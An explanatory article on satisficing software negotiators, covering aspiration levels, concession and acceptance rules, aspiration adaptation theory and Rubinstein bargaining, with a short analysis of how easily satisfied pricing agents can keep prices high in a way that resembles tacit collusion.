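# Satisficing AI negotiators and the risk of collusion

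## What does it mean for a negotiating agent to accept a good-enough outcome?

A satisficing agent accepts an option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best one. The word combines "satisfy" and "suffice", and social scientists first applied it to people and firms, such as a householder who sells to the first bidder above a chosen price or a company that aims for an adequate profit. It also applies to a software agent that negotiates a price on someone's behalf. Such an agent needs a rule for when to stop haggling, and stopping once the offer is good enough is one of the simplest. Satisficing is also relevant to collusion, in which firms that should compete keep their prices high together, because a firm whose profit is already good enough may have no reason to undercut its rivals.

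### A trade with a surplus of 40

If a buyer values a good at 100 and a seller's cost is 60, then at a price p the buyer gains 100 − p and the seller gains p − 60. If they do not trade, both gain nothing. Any trade creates a total gain of 40, called the surplus, because the price cancels out when the two gains are added. The price only determines how the buyer and seller divide the surplus.

An agent's reservation value is the lowest payoff it should accept, equal to what it gets if there is no deal. Here that is zero for both sides, so the buyer should refuse any price above 100 and the seller any price below 60. The prices in between form the range of possible agreements. Mary Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, an MIT teaching handout, calls this the bargaining range and adds that when it is negative (if the seller's cost were 110, for example), the parties can't settle unless one of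 them changes their limit. The US Air Force's Air University uses "bargaining range" for a different quantity, the distance between one party's target and its limit, so "range of possible agreements" is the safer term.

In practice the no-deal payoff is rarely zero. Suppose another supplier would sell the buyer the same good for 90. The buyer then gains 10 by walking away and should pay the first seller no more than 90. The range shrinks to prices between 60 and 90, and the surplus, measured against the new no-deal outcome, falls to 30. Negotiation scholars call the fallback a BATNA, the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Sebenius (2016), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, warns against reading that phrase too literally, because the best alternative may itself be a negotiated deal with someone else, or even further talks with the same counterpart. His rule is that the least acceptable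 agreement should be worth at least the expected value of what would happen after a "no". That expected value can change during a negotiation, so the reservation value has to change with it.

Unlike the reservation point, the aspiration level is the payoff at or above which an agent counts an outcome as good enough. The *reservation point* page of the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School advises negotiators to assess their no-deal alternative, target and reservation point separately, and then to estimate the same things for the other side. In the example, if both agents aspire to a gain of 15, the seller accepts any price from 75 up and the buyer any price from 85 down, so both accept a price between 75 and 85. If both aspire to 25, the seller needs at least 85 and the buyer will pay at most 75, so no price satisfies both, although every price between 60 and 100 leaves both at least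 as well off as walking away. Two fixed aspirations are compatible only when their sum is no larger than the surplus, and usually neither agent can check this because neither knows the other's value or cost.

The principal is the person or firm an agent negotiates for, and the principal often picks the aspiration level. A third party is anyone affected by the deal who has no say in it, such as a customer or an excluded rival. The surplus of 40 includes only the buyer's and seller's gains.

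### Simon's stopping rule

The idea of satisficing comes from the social scientist Herbert Simon. The standard economic model of the 1950s assumed an agent who knows every option, can work out the result of each, ranks all the results on one scale and picks the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon found no evidence that people can or do carry out these computations in situations of any complexity. He proposed replacing the full scale with a payoff function V that equals 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. In his example, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Any offer of at least that much is satisfactory, and he takes the first one he gets.

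This simplification can save an enormous amount of work. Simon applied it to middle-game chess positions, where sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow something like 10²⁴ legal variations. A player who only has to recognise a good move, not prove that it is the best, can look for a clearly won position and drop a line as soon as the opponent has a good reply. That search could take fewer than 100 lines of play.

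Simon considers the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 even if both are satisfactory. One of his replies is that the seller often has to accept or refuse one offer before seeing the next, so a rule of preferring the higher offer doesn't help. Another is that the two-valued function can be a fair approximation where extra money matters much less beyond a certain point. The second reply is weaker for a commercial agent, since a firm can generally use the other $9,000.

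An agent's aspirations determine which offers it will accept. Simon suggests, vaguely by his own account, that aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. A seller who receives only low bids lowers its standard until a bid meets it, so the process tends to end in a choice. Simon says an agent can also respond to failure by keeping its standard and looking for more options. In a negotiation, that would mean proposing a later delivery date or a larger order before giving way on price. In his account, more persistent agents rely more on searching and less on lowering their standards.

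When a deal has several terms, an agent needs a standard for each. Simon came to think it more realistic to set an aspiration for each attribute than one for overall value, as Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) point out in their survey, *Satisficing*. For example, a buyer's agent might require a price of at most 85 and delivery within ten days. It then doesn't need to know how much money each day of faster delivery is worth, but it will reject a price of 86 with delivery tomorrow, which its principal might have gladly accepted.

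Simon introduced the word "satisficing" a year later, in a 1956 paper in *Psychological Review*. As Artinger and colleagues recount, he showed there how an organism with very limited mental powers can survive by using a stopping rule well suited to its environment.

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced his interest in the subject to the playgrounds of Milwaukee. In the mid-1930s the school board and the public works department ran them jointly, and the two heads kept quarrelling over how to split money between maintenance and play supervision. According to textbook economics, they should have shifted funds until the last dollar did equal good in both uses, but nobody could measure the good. Each instead pursued a more achievable goal, a well-kept green space for one and a supervised social place for the other. A principal who tells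 an agent to "gain at least 15 on this purchase" makes the same kind of substitution. The target is easy to check, but it leaves out everything else the principal cares about and did not write down.

### Is a satisficer just a maximiser who counts the cost of looking?

Many economists have preferred to treat stopping early as a form of maximising. In 1961 George Stigler analysed a person shopping for a used car who keeps looking until the expected gain from one more visit no longer covers its cost. Simon had already worked out a version of this in the appendix to his 1955 paper, though his Nobel lecture credits the 1956 one. In his version, a house seller sets an acceptance price each day. The best price for today equals what the seller can expect to get if the house does not sell today and he sets all later prices optimally. The seller works out these prices backwards from the last day.

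The seller in the trade example can calculate which bids are good enough to accept. Suppose one bid arrives on each of three days, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 60 and 100, and the seller will accept any bid on the third day.

- On day three the expected price is 80.
- On day two, therefore, the seller should refuse anything under 80. Half the time the bid beats 80 and averages 90, and half the time the seller waits and expects 80, so the prospect at the start of day two is worth 85.
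- On day one the seller should refuse anything under 85.

If each day of waiting costs 2, the first two thresholds drop to about 82 and 78. In either case, the maximiser sets a threshold and takes the first bid that meets it, as a satisficer would.

So the two can look identical from outside, but they differ in where the standard comes from. To compute 85, the seller had to know how bids are distributed on every remaining day, and Simon argues that real sellers don't have this information. The seller needs it only to set the threshold, since applying the threshold requires only the bid at hand. A seller with what Simon calls a "bumbling" rationality starts high, watches the bids and adjusts, without calculating any probabilities. Simon allowed in the lecture that adjustable aspirations might even lead to the same choices as optimal search in the long run.

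Whether a satisficing seller does worse than an optimizing one depends on what it can know, which is how Artinger and colleagues divide the evidence. Under risk, the agent knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, so an optimal policy exists and satisficing typically falls short of it. Under uncertainty, nobody can list all the outcomes in advance, or the problem is too large to solve. No optimum can be computed in these cases, and simple rules sometimes beat elaborate ones. Haggling over one price with a familiar type of counterpart is close to risk, while negotiating a supply contract in which either side may propose a new clause is closer to uncertainty. More computing power makes the calculations easier, but it does not reveal the other side's reservation value.

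In Simon's house sale, the bids come from many buyers, none of whom chooses the order in which the seller sees them. In a negotiation, the counterpart chooses the offers. If it can guess the agent's aspiration level well, it has an incentive to make its first acceptable offer barely acceptable. A stopping rule that works well with random bids can therefore do badly against a counterpart that knows the rule.

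### Low standards, moving standards and stopping early

People often run three properties together under the name of satisficing, and an agent can have any of them without the others.

A low standard is a low threshold for accepting an offer. A buyer's agent with an aspiration of 5, for example, accepts any price up to 95. It might still collect quotes from five sellers and buy from the cheapest, in which case its low standard costs its principal nothing. Some formal models in the survey by Artinger and colleagues work like this, with an agent that first finds the options that are good enough and then chooses the best of them.

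An agent that adapts its standard over time may start with a very demanding one. A study of online used-car pricing by two of the survey's authors found that virtually all dealers start with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sells. Two nearly identical cars on one lot can therefore have different prices because one has been there longer. These dealers are adaptive, but they are hard to satisfy when a car has just arrived on the lot.

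Stopping at the first acceptable option describes how an agent searches. An agent that insists on a gain of 30 and takes the first price at or below 70 stops early by this definition, even if it seems tough to the seller. Stopping early can even be optimal. In the classic "secretary problem", an employer sees candidates one at a time in random order and cannot return to earlier ones. The policy most likely to get the best candidate is to pass over about the first 37 percent and then hire the first one who is better than all of them.

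A fast "yes" alone, such as a language model's acceptance of an opening offer, does not reveal which property produced it. In an experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), which Artinger and colleagues describe, participants had to work out what each option was worth and indicate their current favourite at every moment. The researchers could therefore see that people moved to better options one by one and stopped when they reached one above a certain level, which a record of final choices would not have shown.

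### What quick agreement can cost

An easily satisfied agent is attractive because it reaches agreement quickly. If both agents in the trade example aspire to only 5, any price from 65 to 95 ends the talks. The value of speed can be expressed with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff for each round of delay. A higher number means more patience. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of 20 in the next round is worth 18 now, so an agent that expects that gain should accept 18 now. This agent would still be maximising, because it would settle to avoid what it would lose by waiting.

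An agent that settles quickly can end up with a smaller share of the surplus. A seller who guesses that the buyer's agent will accept a gain of 5 asks for a price of 95 and keeps 35 of the 40 in surplus. If price is the only term, the total surplus stays the same, and the buyer's principal just loses part of it to the seller. When a deal has several terms, quick agents can also waste surplus by settling on one package when another would have been better for both sides.

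A different problem arises when a second seller, also with a cost of 60, competes for the sale. The buyer takes the lower price, or tosses a coin if the prices are equal. If both sellers ask 95, each makes the sale half the time and gains 17.5 on average. If one then drops to 94, it gets every sale and gains 34 each time. Both asking 95 is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no party can gain by changing only its own. Both asking 60, the competitive benchmark, is a Nash equilibrium because a seller who asked less would lose money and one who asked more would lose the sale.

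Sellers can hold the price at 95 through explicit collusion, where they communicate and agree to do it. They can also do it through tacit collusion, where they have no agreement but each keeps its price above the competitive level because of how the other would respond to undercutting. If one seller drops to 94 and the other responds by charging 60 from then on, the first gains 16.5 once and loses 17.5 in every later round, so a patient seller will not undercut.

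If both sellers instead have an aspiration level of 15, a price of 95 satisfies them, since each averages 17.5, and neither tries another price. At 60, both fall short and start to experiment. They may settle at 95 without any agreement and without either being ready to punish a price cut, so by the definition above they are not colluding, even tacitly, though the buyer still pays 95. Because the posted price is the same in both cases, telling this apart from collusion requires seeing how one seller responds when the other cuts its price.

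Unlike the buyer in that story, some people affected by a sale may not be party to it. Suppose that making the good does 50 worth of harm to the seller's neighbours through noise and dirty water. The trade still yields 40 to the two parties, and two agents with aspirations of 15 will still close it at 80, which gives each 5 more than its target but leaves the parties and neighbours 10 worse off overall. Two maximising agents would also have closed the deal. A more ambitious target would not have protected the neighbours, because neither agent's payoff includes their loss.

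## How do such agents decide what to ask for and when to accept?

The instruction "gain at least 15 on this purchase" doesn't specify how much worse a gain of 14 is than a gain of 15, or whether 25 is better than 15. The designer has to decide both before a software agent can compare deals. The agent also needs a rule for making offers and a rule for accepting them.

### Three ways to write down an aspiration

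Suppose the buyer in the trade example has an aspiration level a of 15 and might get the good for 90, 85 or 75. Its gain x would then be 10, 15 or 25. A designer could turn the aspiration into a goal in any of these ways:

- a threshold, where utility is 1 if x is at least a, and 0 otherwise (Simon's two-valued payoff function)
- a cap, where utility is the smaller of x and a
- a target, where the agent tries to make its expected gain equal to a

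| What the buyer gets | Threshold utility | Capped utility | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for certain | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 15 for certain | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| 25 for certain | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| 10 with probability 2/3, 25 with probability 1/3 | 1/3 | 11.7 | 0 |

A buyer with a threshold of 15 is indifferent between gaining 15 and gaining 25, and between gaining 14 and gaining nothing. It would therefore give up a certain gain of 14 for a one percent chance of 15. A buyer with a cap of 15 would keep the 14. But it also prefers a gain of 1 to no deal, so it will pay 99 for an item it values at 100 if it believes the alternative is nothing. The cap only sets the point where extra money stops mattering, so the buyer needs a separate acceptance rule to keep it from settling for less.

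Under both models, the buyer has no reason to turn down a gain of 25, and under uncertainty it can have a reason to push for one. If the seller might add a delivery charge of up to 10 after the deal, the buyer can be sure of gaining 15 only if it first negotiates a gain of 25. An agent with modest goals can therefore bargain as hard as a maximiser to be certain of reaching them.

The target model removes this motive, because a gain of 25 misses the target of 15 by 10. If only the prices of 90 and 75 are available, the agent can choose 90 with probability 2/3 and 75 with probability 1/3, for an average gain of 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 25 = 15. The target is a goal for the agent's whole policy, not a utility function over deals. A gamble's expected utility is an average of its outcomes' utilities, so it can't be higher than all of them, yet this gamble hits the target even though both of its outcomes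 miss it. A designer might want such a goal if the gain on paper poorly reflects what the principal wants, for example because the cheapest suppliers cut corners. A principal who makes only one purchase may like it less, since the agent gains only 10 two times out of three.

Aspiration-based Q-learning is a way to train an agent of this kind. In ordinary Q-learning, a program learns by trial and error and keeps an estimate, Q, for each action in each situation. Q is the total payoff the program can expect if it takes that action and then carries on as usual. An ordinary Q-learner picks the action with the highest Q. The aspiration-based version picks an action whose Q equals its aspiration. If there isn't one, it mixes the nearest action above with the nearest one below, and takes the higher one with probability

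p = (a − Q_low) / (Q_high − Q_low),

which here is (15 − 10) / (25 − 10) = 1/3.

This gets harder when the agent makes several decisions in a row. The designer could tell the agent to aim for a fixed fraction of the way from the worst option to the best at every step, but that makes the total hard to predict. Suppose a buyer first decides whether to enter talks, where it can gain anything from 0 to 20. If it aims halfway at both steps, it gains 10 when it enters but enters only half the time, so it averages 5.

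The agent could instead start with a target total and subtract each gain as it comes in. But if a buyer aims for 30 over two purchases and the first yields 35, it would have to lose 5 on the second to meet its target. The agent can avoid this by rescaling what remains of its aspiration so that it always lies between the worst and best totals still possible. Rescaling needs accurate values of Q, though. If every estimate is 20 percent too low, a maximiser still picks the right action, because the order of the actions doesn't change, but an agent aiming for 15 would gain 18.75.

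### How a demand falls as time runs out

An agent that knows only its aspiration still has to decide what to propose. *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) presents a widely used method, which the three developed while working on software for British Telecom. The company wanted agents for its sales, design, legal and other departments to bargain over price, time and quality when preparing a quote for a customer's network. Each agent kept its preferences private, so none could compute an optimal offer. The researchers therefore gave the agents simple functions that specify how much to concede and when.

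The best known of these is the concession curve

α(t) = k + (1 − k) · t^(1/β).

Here t is the share of the available time that has passed, from 0 to 1, and α is the share of its price range that the agent has conceded. The constant k sets the opening offer and β sets the shape of the curve. A buyer whose range runs from L to H offers L + α(H − L), and a seller asks for H − α(H − L). Both reach their reservation value at the deadline.

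In the trade example, let k be 0 and let both sides use the range from 60 to 100. (In practice each would have its own range, because it doesn't know the other's limit.) If β is 1 for both, the buyer offers 60 + 40t and the seller asks 100 − 40t. The two prices meet at 80 when t = 0.5.

If the seller instead has a β of 0.5, it asks 100 − 40t². The two prices then meet when t + t² = 1, which gives t ≈ 0.618 and a price of about 84.7. The seller gains almost 5 by holding out longer. With a β of 2, it would have conceded early and sold for about 75.3 at t ≈ 0.382. Faratin and colleagues call tactics with β below 1 "Boulware" and those with β above 1 "Conceder".

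If the buyer also switches to 0.5, the price goes back to 80, but the agents don't agree until t ≈ 0.71. Being tough helps against a softer opponent, but two equally tough agents just finish later and risk not reaching a deal at all. If β is 0.02 for both, each has moved by only about 0.2 when 90 percent of the time has gone, so one late message could lose them the whole surplus.

The same paper also gives an exponential curve, which requires k to be above zero. When k is 0.1 and β is 1, an agent using this curve has conceded about 32 percent of its range by the halfway point, compared with 55 percent on the other curve.

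Faratin and colleagues also describe tactics that don't depend on the clock. Some respond to scarce resources. For example, a buyer who is talking to many sellers can concede more slowly to each. Others imitate the counterpart's latest concessions, which protects an agent from a counterpart that never concedes. An agent can combine tactics by taking a weighted average of their concessions. If the clock-based tactic gives a concession of 2, imitation gives 6, and the clock-based tactic has three times the weight, the agent concedes 3.

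A concession curve is also an aspiration level that falls on a schedule. The linear buyer demands a gain of 40 at the start, 20 halfway through and nothing at the deadline. The formula doesn't justify those numbers, but a cost of delay can, as the next section explains. Baarslag, Hadfi and colleagues note that time-based strategies are mostly rules of thumb, and look for curves that are optimal against particular kinds of acceptance behaviour (*Optimal Non-adaptive Concession Strategies with Incomplete Information*).

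### When to say yes

Agents can use the same curve for their offers and still get very different results, depending on what they accept. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013), in *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation*, compared 102 acceptance rules and settings. The main types were:

- a constant threshold, which accepts any offer worth at least a fixed amount
- an "own next offer" rule, which accepts an offer worth at least as much to the agent as the counter-offer it is about to make
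- a time-based rule, which accepts anything after a set moment
- a combined rule, which applies the "own next offer" rule throughout and, after a set moment near the deadline, also accepts any offer at least as good as the best one received in a recent window

In the combined rule, the window is as long as the time remaining. With 2 percent of the time left, the agent looks back over the previous 2 percent and assumes it won't see a better offer before time runs out.

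The researchers took three of the best bidding programs from a 2010 competition for negotiating agents and replaced their acceptance rules with the one they wanted to test. The three programs then played against all seven programs from the competition. The opponents could make offers but not accept them, so every deal depended on the rule being tested. The four scenarios were buying a laptop, supplying bicycle parts, a tobacco treaty between England and Zimbabwe, and two people shopping for groceries together. They ranged from 27 to 1,600 possible agreements. The researchers tested each rule in 2,520 negotiations of up to three minutes, scored from 0 to 1, with 0 for no deal.

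| Acceptance rule | Average score | Talks that ended in a deal | Average score per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant threshold of 0.20 | 0.492 | 100% | 0.492 |
| Constant threshold of 0.55 | 0.619 | 92% | 0.671 |
| Constant threshold of 0.90 | 0.343 | 36% | 0.952 |
| Own next offer | 0.683 | 81% | 0.843 |
| Own next offer, with some slack | 0.737 | 89% | 0.830 |
| Anything after 95% of the time | 0.648 | 100% | 0.648 |
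| Combined, from 98% of the time | 0.762 | 100% | 0.764 |

The average score is roughly the share of talks that end in a deal multiplied by the average score per deal. A rule can therefore do badly by accepting poor offers or by missing too many deals.

A constant threshold can do either, depending on the scenario. The best threshold was 0.55 overall, but about 0.6 for bicycle parts and between 0.7 and 0.8 for groceries. In the laptop scenario, where both sides privately wanted the same small screen, any threshold up to 0.8 did equally well. An agent facing a new kind of deal doesn't know which of these cases applies. This is a serious problem for simple satisficing, which in its most literal form uses a fixed threshold.

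The "own next offer" rule, which Faratin and colleagues had given their agents, adjusts to the situation because the agent's demand falls over time. But it depends entirely on the bidding, so it never triggers if neither side has conceded enough by the deadline. Almost one in five negotiations using this rule failed. It helps to add some slack, as in the version in the table, where an agent about to propose a deal worth 0.80 to itself will accept one worth about 0.75.

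The time-based rule always gets a deal, but it doesn't limit how bad the deal can be. Suppose a buyer repeats an offer of 60 and accepts whatever price the seller is asking at t = 0.95. The buyer pays about 64 to the seller who asks 100 − 40t², but 99 to a seller who never moves from 99.

The combined rule had the highest average, about 12 percent above the plain "own next offer" rule but only 3 percent above the version with slack. It does worse if the agent holds out for an offer as good as the best one in the entire negotiation, because the counterpart may never make an offer that good again. The agreement rate then falls to 93 percent. The rule can also be exploited, though the competition programs had not been designed to do so, because the counterpart's recent offers set the standard. A seller who has asked 99 all along can ask 99 again near the deadline, and the buyer will accept.

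All these scores come from negotiations with no penalty for delay before the deadline. This favours rules that wait, and a principal who loses money each day would rank the rules differently.

### Several goals at once

The programs in that competition could score any package of terms with a single number. Reinhard Selten's aspiration adaptation theory, which he and Heinz Sauermann began to develop in the early 1960s, is about people who can't do this, because the problem is too complicated or because they don't know how to trade one goal off against another.

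*Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, by Rosenfeld and Kraus, describes how aspiration adaptation works. The decision-maker has several goals, sorted by urgency, and an aspiration level for each. It works on one goal at a time, raising the most urgent aspiration it can if the current ones are achievable and lowering one if they aren't. Other things being equal, it prefers more of any goal, but it has no set rate for trading one goal against another.

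For example, a buyer's agent might want a price of 80, delivery in ten days and a two-year warranty, in that order of urgency. The supplier refuses the package. The agent then asks for a one-year warranty instead, which the supplier accepts in principle. Next, the agent asks for a price of 78. If that fails, it asks for delivery in eight days. It stops when it can't improve any term without giving up something it already has. A program that could put a dollar value on every term could change them all at once, and might find a package that the agent would miss by changing one term at a time.

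Rosenfeld and Kraus tested whether people behave like this. In one task, people shopped for a television whose price in each store was drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200. Each visit cost 15, and shoppers could go back to any earlier store. The optimal policy is to stop as soon as the best price so far is 789 or less, however many stores are left, because at 789 the expected saving from one more visit equals its cost.

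Fifty-three people tried a shopping simulation and described their strategies. Five judges, four of whom were not authors, classified the descriptions. Nobody gave the optimal rule, though a few came close with thresholds such as 800. On average, the judges classified 27.6 of the 53 as fitting the theory, which meant buying at once below some price and otherwise visiting a certain number of stores and taking the cheapest offer. Most of the others used only a price or only a number of stores. Among 41 computer science students who wrote programs for the task, the average was 29.2. Their programs paid an average total of about 830, compared with about 790 for the optimal policy.

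In a second task, people had to set the price and quality of a monopolist's product for 50 periods. The judges found that 15 of 20 written strategies and about 73 percent of 57 programs fitted the theory, usually because they dealt with price first and then quality. The average program earned over 30 percent less than the optimum.

The judges' categories made it easy for a strategy to count as fitting the theory. In the first task, shopping for a television, the only goal was the total cost, so the results show people lowering a standard but show little about how they rank several goals. In the monopoly task, the judges counted a strategy as fitting the theory even if the person searched for a good price and then set quality by a fixed formula.

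To avoid relying on judges, Rosenfeld and Kraus (2011), in *Using Aspiration Adaptation Theory to Improve Learning*, fed the recorded choices of 41 people shopping for a television into a program that infers decision rules. None of the inferred rules was optimal. Thirty combined price with the number of stores, ten used price alone, and one used only the number of stores.

The negotiation tests are closer to what a buyer's agent does. People bargained in pairs over a job offer with six terms or a tobacco treaty with five. They knew exactly how many points each outcome was worth to them, so they could have compared whole packages. Instead, they typically raised 1.3 to 1.4 of their demands per offer and lowered about as many. They also didn't concentrate on the terms worth the most points. In the treaty talks, the size of an aid fund accounted for half the points, yet people revised other terms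 more often.

This pattern fits the theory, but it is weak evidence of how people think. Rosenfeld and Kraus found that two automated negotiators whose designers had not used the theory also changed only one or two terms at a time. Someone who makes small concessions out of caution would show the same pattern.

The theory has better support as a forecasting tool. In the 2011 paper, a standard learning program correctly predicted the terms of people's next offers 69.8 percent of the time in the job talks and 56.0 percent in the treaty talks. When the researchers added data on which terms people usually change at each stage, accuracy rose to 74.5 and 62.8 percent. Predictions from equilibrium strategies did worse than always guessing the most common value.

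### What a counterpart can do with a fixed threshold

A seller who knows that a buyer's agent accepts any price up to 90 will ask for 90, and keeping the limit secret doesn't help the buyer much. If the seller opens at 100 and comes down by 1 each round, the agent will refuse ten times and then accept 90. The seller now knows the limit and can open at 90 with the next buyer that runs the same software. The seller could also estimate the limit from records of past deals. In the television task, Rosenfeld and Kraus averaged the stopping prices from just 50 decisions to buy, and the resulting rule predicted behaviour almost as well as a model trained on nearly 5,000 choices.

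The buyer's principal could set a stricter limit. Against a seller who always finds the limit, this works like a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and there is no deal if the seller's cost is above it. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100. With a limit of 90, the buyer gets a deal three times out of four and gains 10 each time, an average of 7.5. With a limit of 80, it gains 20 but gets a deal only half the time. That average of 10 is the highest any limit can give, but the stricter limit also loses more trades that could have benefited both sides.

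An agent that lowers its demands on a fixed schedule has a similar problem, because its counterpart can wait. If the seller follows the linear curve down from 100, a buyer who keeps repeating 60 will get the good for 60 at the deadline. One remedy is to concede only in response to concessions. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) describes a simple strategy that does this. The agent ranks all possible deals from best to worst. It proposes the next deal on its list only if the other side has made at least as many different proposals as the agent has. Otherwise, it repeats an old one. It accepts any offer that meets its reservation value and is at least as good as the worst deal it is currently willing to propose.

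If both sides of the trade example use this strategy with whole-number prices, they move towards each other one step at a time and settle at 80. If the buyer keeps repeating 60, the seller goes from 100 to 99 and stops there, so it can't be worn down but doesn't make a sale either. The strategy needs no model of the opponent. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues report that it came ninth of 19 in the 2022 edition of the negotiation competition and second of 15 in 2023. Its inventors took its success as a sign that the competition's scenarios may be too simple, and don't recommend it for practical use.

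With three parties, the agent also has to decide whose concessions to match. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues had each agent match the opponent that had conceded least. They had considered matching the one that had conceded most, but two agents with that rule would keep matching each other's concessions while a stubborn third party made none, and could end up proposing a deal that was excellent for the third party and poor for both of them.

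## What does bargaining theory predict when delay is costly?

Game theory can replace the rule of thumb behind a concession curve with demands calculated from how much each side loses by waiting. In the standard model, one agent proposes a price and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal they swap roles, and each agent's payoff shrinks by its discount factor. Earlier offers aren't binding, and each agent knows the other's value or cost and its patience.

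### Working back from a deadline

Osborne's graduate lecture course *ECO2030* (2018) starts with a single round of bargaining. The responder gets nothing if it refuses, so it accepts any offer and the proposer takes everything. In the trade example, the buyer would offer 60 and gain the whole surplus of 40.

Suppose there are two rounds, the buyer proposes first and both discount factors are 0.9. The seller makes the last offer and would take all 40, which is worth 36 to it in round one. The buyer therefore has to offer the seller 36 in round one and keeps 4. With three rounds, the buyer makes the last offer and would take all 40, which is worth 36 to it in round two. The seller must therefore leave the buyer 36 in round two and keeps 4. That 4 is worth 3.6 to the seller in round one, so the buyer offers 3.6 and keeps 36.4.

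The buyer keeps 7.24 with four rounds and 33.48 with five, but 20.94 with 50 rounds and 21.15 with 51. Making the last offer therefore matters a great deal when the deadline is close and very little when it is far away. According to Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein's survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989), the economist Ingolf Ståhl was the first to study alternating offers, and he used this method of working backwards.

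### Rubinstein's result

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) removes the deadline, so there is no last round to work back from. *Binding Agreements I* (Ray, 2006) explains that two agents could each insist on a fixed share forever, with the shares adding up to the whole surplus. Neither could gain by changing its strategy alone, so any division is a Nash equilibrium, and the concept does little to predict which one the agents will reach.

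Some of these strategies include refusals that an agent would regret. If a seller insists on a gain of 25 and the buyer offers 24, the seller should accept, because the 25 it can get next round is worth only 22.5 now. Game theorists therefore use a stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires each agent's strategy to be best from every point the talks could reach, including points they never reach in practice.

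Let d1 be the first proposer's discount factor and d2 the other agent's. Let x be the share of the surplus the first proposer keeps when it proposes, and y the share the other agent keeps when it proposes.

- If the other agent refuses, it proposes next and keeps y, which is worth d2 · y now. This is its continuation value. It accepts anything at least that good, so the first proposer offers exactly that much: x = 1 − d2 · y.
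- When the roles are reversed, the same reasoning gives y = 1 − d1 · x.
- Putting the second equation into the first gives x = 1 − d2 · (1 − d1 · x), and therefore

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 · d2).

This shows that the two shares are consistent with each other, but other equilibria might still exist. Avner Shaked and John Sutton ruled them out by bounding the most and least each agent could get. In the trade example, a proposing seller can't get more than 40, so the buyer never has to offer more than 36 and can secure 4. When the seller proposes, it must therefore leave the buyer at least 3.6, so it can't get more than 36.4. The buyer then never has to offer more than 32.76 and can secure 7.24. These are the same numbers as in the games with deadlines. The bounds converge on 21.05 from both sides, so no other equilibrium payoff is possible.

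With the buyer proposing first, the formula gives these results:

| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Buyer's share | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 52.6% | 21.05 | 18.95 | 78.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 93.75% | 37.50 | 2.50 | 62.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 15.6% | 6.25 | 33.75 | 93.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 71.4% | 28.57 | 11.43 | 71.43 |

When the agents are equally patient, the buyer does better only because it proposes first. If the seller proposed first and both discount factors were 0.9, the price would be 81.05. Patience matters much more than who proposes first. Swapping discount factors of 0.9 and 0.4 between the two agents changes the price by more than 31.

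### Why the agents settle at once

In this equilibrium the seller accepts the first offer, so no delay occurs, but the loss that delay would cause still determines the split. If the buyer made an offer it knew the seller would refuse, the seller would propose next and leave the buyer 18.95, worth 17.05 now. The buyer gets 21.05 by settling at once, which is 4 more. That 4 is the tenth of the surplus that a round of waiting would destroy, and the buyer can keep it because its offer only has to match what the seller would get by waiting.

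The result changes if each round costs a fixed amount of money instead of a fraction of the payoff. Suppose the buyer proposes first, and each round costs the buyer 1 and the seller 2. Rubinstein showed that a first proposer with the lower cost gets the whole surplus, so the buyer gains all 40. If the costs are swapped, the buyer gains only 1. When the costs are equal there are many equilibria, and Binmore and colleagues note that in some of them the agents refuse offers before they agree, so two fully informed agents can waste money on delay.

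Rounding can also undo the prediction. If two people are dividing a dollar in whole cents and both have a discount factor above 0.99, Binmore and colleagues show that every division is an equilibrium again. They didn't think this mattered much, because they judged that people usually distinguish amounts of money more finely than degrees of patience. It may matter more for software. In the trade example with prices in whole cents, the cut-off is a discount factor of 0.99975. Two programs that exchange offers every few seconds, and lose only interest by waiting, have discount factors far above that.

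### Shorter rounds and the Nash solution

The advantage of proposing first shrinks as rounds get shorter. If both agents have a discount factor of 0.9 a day and exchange one offer a day, the first proposer gains 21.05. If they exchange one an hour, it gains 20.04.

Differences in patience still affect the split when rounds are very short. If payoffs decay continuously at rate r1 for the first proposer and r2 for the other agent, the first proposer's share approaches r2 / (r1 + r2) as rounds get shorter. If the buyer proposes first with a daily discount factor of 0.9 and the seller's is 0.4, their decay rates are about 0.105 and 0.916 per day. The buyer's share then approaches 89.7 percent, compared with 93.75 percent when rounds last a day.

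With equal rates, the limit is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. This is the deal that maximises the product of the two agents' gains over having no deal. In the trade example the product is (100 − p)(p − 60), which is 300 at a price of 70 and reaches its maximum of 400 at 80. When the rates differ, the limit maximises a version of the product that gives more weight to the more patient agent's gain.

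Agents who don't mind waiting may still be under pressure to agree if talks could collapse after any refusal. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) also considers this case, and the outcome again approaches the Nash solution. If the chance of collapse is 10 percent and a collapse leaves both agents with nothing, each multiplies future payoffs by 0.9, as an impatient agent would. For a software agent, the risk might be that a session times out or that another customer buys the last of the stock.

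### When a fallback helps

Suppose again that a second supplier would sell the buyer the same good for 90, giving the buyer a gain of 10. How much this option helps the buyer depends on how the buyer would come to buy from that supplier. The following prices assume that the buyer and seller are equally patient and that rounds are very short.

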